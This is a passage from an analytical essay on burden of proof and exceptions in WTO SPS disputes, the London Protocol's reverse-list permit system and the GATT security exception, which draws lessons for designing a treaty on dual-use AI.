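Europe also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a serious possible harm before the science is settled. The WTO Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle had become part of general international law, but it explained what precaution means within the SPS Agreement.

A state cannot use precaution as a free-standing justification for a measure that breaks the agreement's rules, because the negotiators did not include one. They did build precaution into Article 5.7 and into the right to choose a high level of protection. The Appellate Body added that a panel judging whether evidence is sufficient should remember that responsible governments commonly act cautiously when damage to health could be irreversible. But precaution does not override the requirement for a risk assessment.

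Europe had told the panel that it was not relying on Article 5.7. It was therefore asking for the benefit of precaution without accepting Article 5.7's duties to seek more evidence and review the measure.

### The four conditions for a provisional measure

The WTO Appellate Body set out the conditions of Article 5.7 in *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999). Japan prohibited imports of eight crops from the United States, including apples, cherries and walnuts, because they could carry the codling moth, a pest. An exporting country could have the ban lifted by proving that a treatment, in practice fumigation with methyl bromide, protected Japan as well as the ban did. Japan then required new tests for each additional variety of the same crop. The United States accepted testing each crop but challenged the requirement to test each variety.

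Japan invoked Article 5.7, under which a state may adopt a provisional measure only if:

1. the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient; and
2. it adopts the measure on the basis of the pertinent information available.

It may keep the measure only if:

3. it seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk; and
4. it reviews the measure accordingly within a reasonable period of time.

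A measure must meet all four conditions to be exempt from Article 2.2. Japan argued that meeting the first two should be enough, but the Appellate Body rejected that argument.

On the third condition, Japan said it was learning from experience as it successfully imported more varieties. The Appellate Body accepted that Article 5.7 does not prescribe how a state collects information or require it to find an answer. But the information must be relevant to the risk. Japan's information did not address whether differences between varieties affected how well fumigation worked, which was the reason for the tests.

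A reasonable time for review depends on the case, including how hard the information is to obtain. The duty to review had existed only since the SPS Agreement took effect in January 1995, but the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that Japan had taken too long, because the missing information would have been relatively easy to collect.

The case also shows that the outcome can depend on exactly what a party must prove. For apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts, the panel found that Japan lacked sufficient evidence for its tests. For apricots, pears, plums and quince, it said that it did not have enough evidence to reach the same conclusion. Brazil, a third party, objected that this rewarded Japan for its own lack of evidence, and that the absence of evidence ought to prove the breach. The Appellate Body also found that the tests for those four crops breached Article 5.1, but for a different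 reason, which was that Japan's risk assessment did not even mention testing by variety.

The burden of proof did help Japan on one point. The panel had found that Japan could have used a less restrictive alternative, measuring how much fumigant each variety absorbed. The panel had worked this out with its experts' help, and the United States had never specifically argued it. Japan appealed, arguing that a panel may not make the complainant's case for it, and the Appellate Body reversed the finding.

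### Insufficient evidence is different from uncertainty

Almost all science leaves some uncertainty, so if any uncertainty allowed a state to use Article 5.7, hardly any measure would need a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body addressed this problem in *Japan – Apples* (2003), a dispute over restrictions Japan had imposed to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. It held that the available evidence is insufficient only if, as a whole, it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, whether in numbers or in words. Scientific uncertainty alone does not meet that test. Scientists had studied fire blight extensively, so Japan could not rely on Article 5.7 merely because some questions remained open.

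When scientists disagree and a qualified minority believes that a product is dangerous, a state can usually carry out a risk assessment and follow the minority view under Article 5.1. Article 5.7 instead covers cases in which gaps in the evidence prevent a state from reaching a sufficiently objective conclusion, according to the summary of earlier rulings in the WTO's *Korea* (2019). Those rulings also describe insufficient evidence as a temporary condition, and the mere possibility of further research does not make the evidence insufficient.

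Prevost (2005) argues that *Japan – Apples* and earlier rulings confined precaution almost entirely to Article 5.7. Prevost describes the provision's requirements as rigorous but realistic, and sees them as a guard against protectionism.

A dispute about the Fukushima nuclear accident shows most clearly how the four conditions apply to a developing emergency. After the accident in March 2011, South Korea required extra tests on some Japanese food in which it found traces of radioactive caesium or iodine. In 2012 it banned pollock and cod from certain prefectures. In September 2013, after news of further leaks from the plant, it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and extended the extra tests to fish and livestock products. A WTO panel examined each step in *Korea* (2018). The Appellate Body later set aside the panel's findings on Article 5.7 for a procedural reason, so they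 have no legal effect, but they are still a useful worked example.

| Korean measure | Was the evidence insufficient? | Did Korea base it on available information? | Did Korea seek more information? | Did Korea review it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bans on pollock and cod, 2012 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on all fishery products from eight prefectures, 2013 | No | No | Yes | No |
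| Extended extra tests, 2013 | No | No | Yes | No |

In 2011 nobody knew how much radioactive material had escaped or of what kinds, and Japan itself was taking emergency measures without a risk assessment. The panel thought the evidence was good enough by 2012 and 2013. Korea listed many things it still did not know, such as how much radioactive material remained in the reactors or had settled on the seabed. The panel's experts replied that none of this was critical to assessing the risk from eating the food, because laboratories could measure the contamination in the food directly. The panel sympathized with Korea's fear of another accident but regarded that possibility as a permanent uncertainty at any nuclear plant, and said Korea could adopt new measures if one happened.

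Korea also had to show that its information supported the 2013 measures. It supplied a list of studies, but when it announced the ban it cited public concern, an unpredictable situation and limited data from the Japanese government. The panel did not accept these as the kind of information that Article 5.7 requires.

Every measure failed the review condition, including the 2011 tests that met the other three. Korea drew up a plan in February 2014 and completed every step except preparing the final report. A group of civilian experts continued some of the work, but Korea told the panel that this group did not represent the government. The group suspended its activities when Japan began the dispute in 2015. The panel found no legitimate reason for the delay.

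The duty to review works somewhat like an expiry date for a provisional measure, except that the date is not fixed in advance. It suits dangers that scientists can gradually come to understand, such as the spread of contamination after an accident, better than it suits dual-use AI. More testing may well reveal how capable a model is, and a state could review a restriction in light of the results. But further study of a project's code and data may never reveal whether its purpose is defensive or offensive. A rule modelled on Article 5.7 would then be based on the assumption that doubts will shrink when they might be permanent, and the restricting state could lose its right to act while the danger remained.

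### Who must prove that Article 5.7 applies?

The SPS Agreement does not specify which side must prove that the four conditions of Article 5.7 are met, and tribunals have disagreed.

In the two disputes over Japanese fruit restrictions, Japan invoked the article and bore the burden of proof. According to the WTO panel in the Korean case, neither the earlier panels nor the Appellate Body questioned this. The Appellate Body had described the article as a "qualified exemption" from the duty to have sufficient evidence, which makes the article sound like a defence.

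A panel took a different view in 2006 in *EC – Biotech*, a dispute about European controls on genetically modified crops. It treated Article 5.7 as a right alongside the duty in Article 5.1 to carry out a risk assessment. The panel reasoned that this duty applies only when Article 5.7 does not, so a complainant who alleges a breach of Article 5.1 must make a prima facie case that the measure is inconsistent with both provisions. It drew on the distinction between exceptions and rights in *EC – Tariff Preferences*, a 2004 Appellate Body ruling on lower tariffs for developing countries.

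Korea tried to take this reasoning further. Japan had complained that Korea's measures discriminated against Japanese food and restricted trade more than necessary, but it had not alleged a breach of Article 5.1 or 5.7. Korea argued that without a claim under Article 5.7, the panel had to presume that the measures satisfied it.

The panel rejected Korea's argument that the complainant had to show that Article 5.7 did not apply. It applied the ordinary rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, so Korea had to show that the evidence had been insufficient, as it claimed. Under Korea's approach, the panel said, a respondent could escape a range of obligations by calling its measure provisional and offering no proof. Every complainant would then have to spend time arguing in advance that Article 5.7 did not apply, even when the article was irrelevant to the dispute.

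On appeal, the WTO Appellate Body did not consider whether the panel had put the burden of proof on the right party. It found that Korea had cited Article 5.7 only to help interpret the provisions on which Japan relied, not as a defence. Korea had told the panel in its closing statement that the panel had no authority to make findings under the article. The Appellate Body concluded that the panel had exceeded its mandate by deciding whether the measures met the article's four conditions, and declared those findings "moot and of no legal effect".

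Korea also won most of the rest of the appeal. The panel had found discrimination after comparing radiation levels in Japanese food with those in food from elsewhere. The Appellate Body held that the panel should also have considered conditions in Japan's territory that could contaminate food, even if they had not yet done so. As the complainant, Japan had to prove that conditions in Japan and other countries were similar, and the Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding that they were. It did not decide whether better evidence could have proved this. It also reversed the finding that the measures were more restrictive than necessary, so Korea did not have to lift its ban.

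There is no authoritative answer on who bears the burden of proof under Article 5.7, because there is no working Appellate Body to settle the question. The panel's view in the Korean case seems more practical. The restricting state knows which gaps in the evidence worried it, which studies it used and what it has done since. A complainant can find published science, but it may have no way of knowing whether another government has a review under way.

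### How closely the panel looks

A state can win or lose because of the standard of review as well as the burden of proof. In the hormones case, Europe asked for the lenient standard in the WTO's anti-dumping agreement, under which a panel must accept a government's assessment of the facts if it was proper, unbiased and objective, even if the panel would have reached a different conclusion. The WTO Appellate Body refused because the negotiators had written that standard only into the anti-dumping agreement. It said that panels must instead make an "objective assessment of the facts", without repeating the government's whole investigation or deferring to it completely. That gave panels little guidance on how closely to review cases between those extremes.

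Ten years later the Appellate Body was more specific, in its October 2008 ruling in *US – Continued Suspension*. Europe had kept its ban after losing in 1998, and the United States and Canada had retaliated with extra duties on European goods. In 2003, relying on new studies, Europe adopted a new law that banned one hormone permanently and the other five provisionally. It then argued that the retaliation should stop. The Jean Monnet Center (2025), a research centre at New York University's law school, reprints the ruling, among others, for its course on trade law.

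The Appellate Body held that the state carries out the risk assessment and the panel only reviews it. The panel should identify the scientific basis of the measure and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. It should then ask whether the reasoning is coherent and objective and whether the results reasonably support the measure, but not whether the assessment is correct. The panel in that case was wrong to survey its experts and rely on the view that most of them held or that seemed best argued. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against the European ban but could not itself determine whether the ban was lawful.

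The question a panel must answer can matter more than which side bears the burden of proof. Suppose that a panel has heard all the scientists and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a residue in meat causes cancer. If it must decide, on a more-likely-than-not standard, whether the residue is dangerous, the restricting state loses whichever side bears the burden. A complainant who had to prove safety would succeed, because the residue is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and a respondent who had to prove danger would fail. Now suppose that the panel only has to decide whether a respectable minority of scientists reasoned coherently and supported the ban. If it is 80 per cent sure that they did, the state wins whichever side bears the burden.

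In this example, the result changes because the panel has to answer a different question. The scientific evidence is the same in both cases, and the burden of proof makes no difference. A tribunal under an AI treaty might find it almost impossible to decide whether a project was defensive or offensive, but fairly easy to decide whether inspectors had considered the evidence carefully and reached a conclusion it could support. A lenient standard of review would therefore reduce the number of cases that depend on the burden of proof by giving more power to whoever made the first decision, which might be an international inspectorate or the developer's own government.

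### Is there a real line between an exception and a right?

Who bears the burden of proof in these cases depends on whether a tribunal treats a provision as an exception to a rule or as a right with conditions. *Genetically Modified Rules* (Broude 2007), an article on *EC – Biotech*, calls the distinction between rules, exceptions and rights awkward. Drafters can often write the same policy either way. A treaty could forbid import bans except those based on a risk assessment, or it could give states the right to ban imports on the basis of a risk assessment. Both versions allow and prohibit the same things, but a tribunal might make the respondent prove that its ban is based on a risk assessment under the first version, and make the complainant prove that it is not under the second.

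The distinction also leads to different treatment of similar dangers. France's asbestos ban fell under the GATT, so France would have had to justify it under Article XX if Canada had proved a breach. If France had banned a cancer-causing contaminant in food, it could have relied on the SPS Agreement, and the exporting country would have had to show that the science did not support the ban. It is hard to see why a government should bear a heavier burden when its citizens inhale a carcinogen than when they eat one. Horn and Mavroidis point out that the WTO's members never wrote a general rule on the burden of proof. Tribunals therefore had to infer an answer from wording that the negotiators may have chosen for other reasons.

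Even tribunals have sometimes been wary of using a provision's label to assign the burden of proof. The WTO panel in the Korean case cited an Appellate Body ruling on Canadian renewable energy that calling a provision a "derogation" does not determine in advance who must prove that its requirements are met.

The best defence of the distinction between exceptions and rights is that it reflects what states agreed to when they signed. The preamble to the SPS Agreement records that members wanted to encourage common standards "without requiring Members to change their appropriate level of protection". A state that cared about strict food safety could sign on that understanding. If a panel later required it to justify every departure from a Codex recommendation, the recommendation would become the legal default, and the state would have lost something it had bargained to keep. The GATT, by contrast,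 starts from open trade. On this view, a tribunal that draws the distinction is trying to preserve the starting point the parties chose in each treaty.

This defence works well for Article 3.3, where the preamble and the text both support it. It works less well for Article 5.7, because Article 2.2 introduces that article with the words "except as provided for", while Article 5.7 itself is worded as a permission.

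A tribunal can also split the work of raising and proving an issue between the parties. In *EC – Tariff Preferences*, the Appellate Body classed the clause allowing lower tariffs for developing countries as an exception, but one of special importance to the WTO's members. It therefore required the complainant to identify which of the clause's conditions it believed the respondent had broken, and the respondent to prove that it had met them. Under the same approach to Article 5.7, Japan would have had to allege at the outset that Korea had, for example, failed to review its measures, and Korea would then have had to prove that it had reviewed them.

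## How does the London Protocol ban all dumping except what it lists?

The London Protocol allows dumping at sea only if the member states have agreed to put the material on the reverse list and a national authority has then issued a permit for the particular load.

### From a blacklist to a reverse list

The London Convention of 1972 also requires permits. It bans dumping certain hazardous materials, and requires a special permit for some others and a general permit for all other waste, according to *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, is the secretariat for both treaties.

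The two treaties differ most over materials that nobody has considered yet. Suppose a factory starts to produce a new chemical by-product. Under the Convention as first written, a state could permit dumping it until the members agreed to move it to a stricter list. Under the Protocol, no state may permit dumping it until the members agree to add it to the list of allowed materials, so the ban holds while they study the by-product or disagree about it.

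North Sea states had already tried something similar. In 1987 their ministers agreed to stop dumping industrial waste there unless they had no practical alternative on land and could show that the waste posed no risk to the sea. Two years later the Oslo Commission, which ran the regional treaty on dumping, adopted a "prior justification procedure" that required a state to make that case to the other members before it licensed the dumping.

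The Convention's members were also adding bans. In 1993 they prohibited the dumping of low-level radioactive waste, agreed to phase out the dumping of industrial waste by the end of 1995, and banned the burning of industrial waste at sea. By then it was probably simpler to list what was still allowed. The Protocol's preamble refers to both the regional treaties and the Convention's "evolution towards approaches based on precaution and prevention".

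### What the Protocol forbids

Five articles contain the main rules. The official British text is the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (2016).

Article 3 requires states to take a precautionary approach and act when there is "reason to believe" that material put into the sea is likely to cause harm, even without conclusive evidence of cause and effect. This duty is permanent, whereas precaution in the SPS Agreement mainly permits a state to restrict something for a time. Article 3 also requires states to promote practices that make the polluter pay, and not to turn one kind of pollution into another. A state can make the duty of precaution harder to enforce by declaring that nobody can take it to arbitration over that duty without its consent.

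Article 4 bans all dumping except of listed materials, which require a permit. IMO's *Revised Guidance on the National Implementation of the London Protocol* gives the example of a ship whose cargo of corn has got wet and become useless. The master and the owner agree that dumping it in the high seas would be cheap and almost harmless. Corn is on the list, as organic material of natural origin, but the owner must still get a permit first. A state may also ban the dumping of listed materials.

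Article 5 bans burning waste at sea and has no list of exceptions. Article 6 bans exporting waste to other countries for dumping or burning at sea. Without Article 6, a state could keep its own waters clean by sending its waste to a country outside the Protocol.

Article 8 has two emergency exceptions, which can both cover materials not on the list. If human life or a ship is in danger, the crew may dump without a permit when this appears to be the only way to avert the danger and will very probably do less damage than not dumping. They must report it to IMO immediately. In one example from the guidance, the master of a ship whose cargo is leaking flammable gas may release the dangerous part of the cargo but not the rest. In slower emergencies, a state may issue a special permit after consulting IMO and any countries likely to be affected. It might do this to sink a badly damaged ship that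 is blocking a busy shipping lane.

The first of these emergency rules provides a defence after the fact, though the system otherwise requires permission in advance. An AI treaty with a permit system would probably need a similar defence, for example to let a developer retrain a model quickly while attackers were exploiting a flaw in it.

### What is on the list

The list in Annex 1 had seven categories in 1996. The members have since added one and removed another.

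| Material | Conditions and changes |
|---|---|
| Dredged material | On the list since 1996 |
| Fish waste | Includes waste from industrial fish processing |
| Ships, platforms and other structures | The owner must first remove, as far as possible, anything that could float or pollute, and the wreck must not seriously obstruct fishing or navigation |
| Inert, inorganic geological material | On the list since 1996 |
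| Organic material of natural origin | On the list since 1996 |
| Bulky items, mainly of iron, steel or concrete | Only from places such as isolated small islands with no practicable alternative, and on the same conditions as ships |
| Carbon dioxide captured from industrial processes | Added in 2006, for storage beneath the seabed |
| Sewage sludge | On the original list, but removed by an amendment in force since January 2023 |

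Material with more than a trivial level of radioactivity is ineligible whatever its category.

Almost everything on the list is a physical material, so an inspector can often check a load's category by looking at it or testing a sample. Bulky items are the main exception, because their eligibility also depends on where the waste comes from. The ease of checking most categories helps explain why a closed list is workable for dumping. A list of approved AI projects would be harder to police if it named purposes, because an inspector could not identify a project's purpose by testing a sample.

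Annex 1 lists the materials that "may be considered for dumping". Being listed only makes a material eligible, and the applicant must still go through the assessment in Annex 2.

### One permit from start to finish

Suppose a port wants to deepen its shipping channel and dump 300,000 cubic metres of mud at sea. Annex 2 of the Protocol sets out the steps it would follow. The IEA Database Project, a collection of environmental treaties, reprints the annex in full.

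The port starts with a waste prevention audit. A factory would have to ask whether it could change its product or process to create less waste. A port can do little about the amount of mud a river carries, so for dredged material the aim is to find and control the sources of contamination. If copper is leaking from a shipyard upstream, several local and national agencies will probably have to work together to stop it. Until they succeed, the port may use special disposal techniques to manage the contamination.

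The application must then show that the port has properly considered the alternatives. Annex 2 ranks them, starting with re-use, such as using clean sand to rebuild a beach, and recycling. Destroying or treating the hazardous parts comes next, and disposal on land, in the air or in water comes last. The authority must refuse the permit if it determines that there are appropriate opportunities to re-use, recycle or treat the mud without undue risk or disproportionate cost.

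The port also has to describe the mud in detail. It must give the origin, quantity and average composition, and explain how toxic the contaminants are, how long they last and whether they build up in living things. The authority compares the results with its country's Action List, which sets limits for substances such as mercury and cadmium. Each country chooses its own upper limit for a substance and may add a lower one. If the upper limit for mercury were 1 milligram per kilogram and the lower limit 0.3, for example, the port's mud would fall into one of three groups:

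- At 0.2 milligrams, the mercury would be of little concern.
- At 0.6 milligrams, the authority would need a more detailed assessment before it could decide.
- At 1.4 milligrams, the port could not dump the mud unless treatment or special handling made it acceptable.

Next the port needs a site. It must collect information on the site's water and seabed, on other uses of the area such as fishing, and on how much the mud would add to the substances already reaching the site. This information goes into an "Impact Hypothesis", which Annex 2 describes as a short statement of the expected consequences of disposal at sea and on land. The assessment must use reasonably conservative assumptions and compare the options on health risks, environmental harm, accidents, economics and effects on future uses. If it shows that dumping is worse than an alternative, the authority should refuse the permit.

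The authority should issue a permit only when all the evaluations are complete and it has settled how to monitor the dumping. The permit specifies the material, its source, the site, the method, and the required monitoring and reporting. Monitoring then checks whether the port is meeting the conditions and whether the predictions were right. The authority should review the permit regularly and can change or revoke it.

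### Who loses when the evidence is unclear?

Annex 2 never mentions a burden of proof, but its instructions on missing information have much the same effect. If the port describes its mud too poorly for a proper assessment, the mud "shall not be dumped". If there isn't enough information to determine the likely effects of a disposal option, the authority should not consider that option further. In both cases doubt counts against the applicant, and nobody else has to show that the mud is dangerous.

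The wording on alternatives is less strict. The port has to demonstrate that it gave them appropriate consideration, which is easier than proving that none would work. The authority must refuse the permit only if it determines that a suitable opportunity to re-use, recycle or treat the mud exists. If it cannot tell whether one exists, this rule does not require it to refuse. Similarly, WTO tribunals do not require a state defending a measure as necessary under GATT Article XX to rule out alternatives that nobody has named.

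A port cannot escape the upper limits on an Action List by arguing that its mud is harmless, as it could under a rebuttable presumption. It has to change the mud or handle it differently. That makes the rule easier to apply, but the rule depends on having something relevant to measure. A FLOP limit would lack the direct link to harm that a mercury limit has, because it would reveal little about a model's purpose.

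National authorities make all these decisions, without approval from any international body. Each country writes its own Action List, so the same mud could pass in one country and fail in another. In many countries the port is publicly owned, so one part of the state applies to another for a permit. Other countries learn of the permit mainly through the annual reports that members must send to IMO.

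A state that thinks another has wrongly issued a permit can ask for negotiation and, if that fails after twelve months, arbitration. The Protocol does not specify who bears the burden of proof in arbitration. Under the usual rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, the objecting state would have to show that the permitting authority had not followed Annex 2. So although the port had to prove its case to get the permit, the objecting state would have to prove the permit was wrongly issued, with less access to the evidence.

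### How the members change the list

The first burden falls on states that want to add a material to Annex 1. Any member can propose an amendment, and IMO must circulate it at least six months before the meeting that considers it. To pass, it needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Members must base the decision on scientific or technical considerations and may also consider legal, social and economic ones, but the Protocol sets no standard of proof. Supporters only have to persuade enough other governments, and if they fail, the material stays banned.

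Once a material is on the list, this burden shifts to any state that wants to remove it. That state must win the two-thirds majority, and until it does, national authorities may keep issuing permits to dump the material.

An amendment to Annex 1 or 2 takes effect 100 days after the vote for every member that has not declared by then that it cannot accept it. An amendment to the articles needs the same majority at the meeting, but it takes effect only after two-thirds of all members (37 of 55) have formally accepted it, and then only for those that have. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by a change to the annexes but helps to block a change to the articles.

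The four amendments adopted so far show how much this matters. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025) gives the latest counts for the two not yet in force.

| Amendment | Part changed | Adopted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow carbon dioxide storage beneath the seabed | Annex 1 | 2 November 2006 | In force for all members since February 2007 |
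| Allow export of carbon dioxide for such storage | Article 6 | 30 October 2009 | Not in force, with 15 of the 37 acceptances needed by November 2025 |
| Regulate marine geoengineering | Articles and new annexes | 18 October 2013 | Not in force, with 9 of the 37 acceptances needed by November 2025 |
| Remove sewage sludge | Annexes 1 and 2 | 7 October 2022 | In force since 15 January 2023, except for members that objected |

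### Carbon dioxide: quickly on the list, slowly across borders

Carbon capture and storage collects carbon dioxide from power stations or factories and pumps it deep underground. The Protocol counts storing waste in the seabed from ships or platforms as dumping, and carbon dioxide was not on the 1996 list. The Protocol entered into force in March 2006, and its members added carbon dioxide to the list that November. By February 2007, a national authority could permit a storage project.

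A country without suitable rock beneath its own waters still could not send its carbon dioxide to one that had it, because Article 6 forbids the export of waste for dumping. Negotiators had written that ban to stop evasion, not to prevent two willing members from using a well-regulated site. The members agreed on an exception in 2009, but it needed formal acceptances because it changed an article.

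Governments have been slow to accept the amendments, though few seem to object to them. The London Convention and London Protocol's *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting* (2024) records several delegations saying their domestic procedures were under way. France had finished its administrative steps in July 2024 and expected parliament to take until 2025. South Africa was considering all four amendments together to avoid changing its law piecemeal. Switzerland, which has no coast, called the export amendment an "absolute necessity" and urged others to accept it.

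The number of acceptances rose from 12 in late 2024 to 15 a year later. At that rate, the amendment would need about seven more years to reach the required 37. That requirement rises as the Protocol gains members. In 2016, when it had 47 members, 32 acceptances would have been enough. Each new member that joins without accepting the amendment makes it slightly harder to bring into force.

To get around this, the members agreed in 2019 that states could apply the export amendment provisionally, before it entered into force. By November 2025, twelve states had declared that they would, and there were ten bilateral agreements, many with Norway. Dixon's organisation, IEAGHG, studies carbon capture and attends the meetings as an observer. It credits this arrangement with making possible Norway's Northern Lights project, which is now operating.

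That solution works because the amendment loosens a rule. The states that have to accept it are the ones that want to trade carbon dioxide, so they have good reason to sign up. An amendment that tightens a rule lacks this advantage, because the states most in need of restraint have the least reason to accept it.

### Sewage sludge: what it took to close a category

Sewage sludge is the only material the members have taken off the list. Maritime Journal's *Ban enforced on dumping sewage at sea* reports that South Korea and Mexico proposed removing it. According to IMO, a worldwide review had found that sludge dumping had declined considerably over recent decades, that many regional treaties and national laws already prohibited it, and that there were other ways to deal with the sludge. In 2021 the members agreed that this was enough evidence for an amendment, which they adopted a year later.

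The argument for removing sludge from the list was largely that the world had little need left for the exception. That made the vote easier, but it also meant sludge had stayed on the list for 26 years. The 100-day rule speeds up only the stage after governments have agreed.

IMO's *Resolution LP.6(17)* (2022), which contains the amendment, forbids new permits but lets existing ones run until they expire, or until 31 May 2027 at the latest. The 2024 meeting report names Canada, China and Finland as the members for which the amendment had not taken effect. Canada replied that it had deposited its acceptance in 2022. Finland already banned the practice in its waters and expected its parliament to approve the amendment in early 2025. China said its domestic procedures were under way.

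A member could opt out of the stricter rule, but it had to make a declaration and then answer questions about it in front of the other members. Most governments made no declaration, so the rule bound them.

### Ocean fertilisation and the problem of purpose

The reverse list covers only dumping, which the Protocol defines as deliberate disposal at sea. Placing something in the sea "for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof" is not dumping, unless it is contrary to the Protocol's aims. Without this exclusion, cables and scientific instruments might have to be on the list before anyone could place them on the seabed.

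Ocean fertilisation exposed the weakness of that definition. It involves spreading iron or another nutrient so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. A company that does this is not trying to get rid of its iron, so it can argue that the ban does not apply. In 2008 the members of both treaties decided that fertilisation did fall within their scope. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that, under that decision, research may fall outside the definition of dumping if it meets certain requirements, while states should treat deployment as dumping and not allow it.

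This is a dual-use problem, because the same ship may be allowed or forbidden to spread the same iron in the same place, depending on whether the project counts as legitimate scientific research. That is especially unclear when a project both collects data and sells carbon credits. Dixon reports that many countries are concerned about the large number of private projects that use the sea to remove carbon dioxide, which seek income from credits and do not necessarily have permits or share their results.

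The 2013 amendment was meant to give the rules a firmer legal basis. Its central article, quoted in Climate Diplomacy's *Marine geoengineering including ocean fertilization to be regulated under amendments*, forbids states to let anyone place matter in the sea for "marine geoengineering activities listed in Annex 4", unless the listing provides for permits. Annex 4 currently covers ocean fertilisation, with an exception for research.

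The London Protocol uses a reverse list for dumping, but the amendment's Annex 4 lists the activities that states must restrict and leaves all others alone, as the 1972 Convention did. The negotiators presumably saw that a ban on placing anything in the sea for any unlisted purpose would have applied to cables, harbours and fish farms. But their choice brought back the Convention's main weakness, because new techniques are not covered until the members add them.

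According to IMO, in 2024 the members gave priority to studying four more techniques: making seawater more alkaline, sinking plant matter to store carbon, spreading reflective material on the surface, and brightening clouds over the sea. The members can't add these to Annex 4 by the fast procedure, because an annex that depends on a change to the articles cannot take effect before that change does. Dixon describes a continuing debate about whether they may amend the 2013 amendment before it enters into force.

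Nine countries, eight in Europe plus Australia, had accepted the amendment by November 2025, twelve years after its adoption. Meanwhile, the members have relied on resolutions and statements. A 2023 statement, summarised in IMO's *45th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention*, called for states to defer these kinds of geoengineering, except for legitimate research. In 2025, according to IMO, the members drew up a work plan to win more ratifications of both the Protocol and the amendment.

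A ban with a closed list of exceptions therefore covers only what falls within its definition of the banned activity. If an AI treaty banned "training" except by approved techniques, a developer could argue that a new way of improving a model was not training. The drafters would have to choose between a broad definition that covered much ordinary computing and a narrow one that needed constant revision.

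### Compliance and the states outside

In October 2024 the Protocol had 55 members and the Convention 87, with 101 states belonging to at least one, which implies that 41 belonged to both and 46 to the Convention alone. The older lists of banned and restricted materials still apply to those 46 states, including the United States, which signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

It is hard to establish whether members follow the rules, because fewer than half of them report. Every member should tell IMO each year what permits it has issued, or that it has issued none. By the autumn of 2024, only 42 of the 101 members had done so for 2021, and 30 for 2022, although late reports were still possible. Fifty-one had sent no report for any year from 2018 to 2022. Based on 2024 membership, about 58 per cent of the Protocol's members reported for 2021, compared with 22 per cent of those in the Convention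 alone.

States may fail to report for reasons other than illegal dumping. Some probably issued no permits and saw no need to report that. Others lack staff or expertise. Thailand, which is preparing to join, asked IMO for a workshop on how to assess waste and set up a permit system. The reporting software has also caused trouble, and a consultant was still working on the function for reporting that no permits were issued. But with so little information, other members cannot tell a country that applies Annex 2 carefully from one that approves every application. The United States told the London Convention and London Protocol meeting that the low reporting rate made it difficult to track how the treaties were being carried out.

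Even states that actively use the rules can be slow to report. Denmark told the meeting that it had agreements with five countries on moving carbon dioxide but had so far notified IMO of only one.

The parties respond to poor compliance mostly with help. They elect a Compliance Group and may offer advice, assistance or cooperation to a state in difficulty. South Korea, for example, funded a national workshop in Madagascar and runs a master's degree for officials from other countries. Each state must punish offenders under its own law, and arbitration is available in theory. This approach suits states that want to comply but can't, but it does little to stop a government that deliberately issues improper permits and doesn't disclose them.

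Shared responsibility causes further gaps. The *Wakashio*, which sailed under Panama's flag for a Japanese operator, was wrecked in the waters of Mauritius, and its remains were disposed of at sea. At the 2024 meeting, Greenpeace asked whether anyone had reported the disposal. Japan answered that when waste is loaded in a country outside both treaties, the dumping vessel's flag state must issue the permit, and that the dumping vessel in this case had not flown Japan's flag.

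The Protocol's permit rules would not have applied if the waste had been loaded in a non-member's territory onto a ship registered in another non-member. A port can't easily take advantage of this, because mud is heavy and Article 6 forbids members to export it for dumping. AI developers could move more easily, since they can rent computing power abroad and send code and data there within hours. An AI treaty modelled on the Protocol would need a version of Article 6 that covers members' companies when they train models in countries outside the agreement.

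## What happens when each state judges its own exception?

A burden of proof constrains a state claiming an exception only if someone else decides whether the state has met it. Disputes under two treaties have tested how far a state may judge its own case. The GATT's security exception covers action that a state "considers necessary", and the international whaling convention lets each state issue its own permits to kill whales for research. Under both treaties, international judges decided that they could review part of the state's claim, and a losing state later found a way to avoid further review.

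### The GATT's security exception

GATT Article XXI, which Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint, lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It also protects "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only if the action:

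- relates to nuclear materials;
- relates to trade in arms or to supplies for a military establishment; or
- is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Article XX does not contain the phrase "which it considers," and the state must convince a panel that its measure is necessary. The dispute over Article XXI is about how much that phrase covers. On the widest reading, the state decides everything, including whether there is an emergency, so the clause is entirely self-judging. On narrower readings, the state decides what is necessary, and perhaps what its essential interests are, but a panel decides whether one of the listed circumstances exists.

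No WTO panel had to choose between these readings until Ukraine challenged Russia. After relations collapsed in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. From 2016, lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan had to detour through Belarus and pass special checkpoints, and Russia banned the transit of some goods. Russia argued that the panel had no power to go further once Russia had invoked Article XXI, and it offered no defence under the ordinary trade rules. The United States, as a third party, argued that the dispute was "non-justiciable" because no legal criteria exist for judging a state's view of its own security.

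The WTO panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the list of circumstances limits a state's discretion and would be pointless if the state could declare any item on it satisfied. Outsiders can also check whether a war or emergency exists.

The panel found support in the 1947 negotiations. The American delegation, which proposed the clause, had debated internally whether each state should interpret the whole exception for itself, and voted against this. An American delegate then told the other countries that an exception for anything related to security "would permit anything under the sun". But the delegate also said that nobody could deny a state at war the right to determine its own security interests. The panel divided the decisions in a similar way.

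| Question | Who decides | How closely the panel checks |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a war or other emergency? | The panel | Fully, as a question of fact |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel | Fully, by comparing dates |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state | It must describe them in good faith, and in more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict |
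| Does the measure protect those interests? | The state | The link must not be implausible |
| Is the measure necessary? | The state | Not at all |

### How little Russia had to prove

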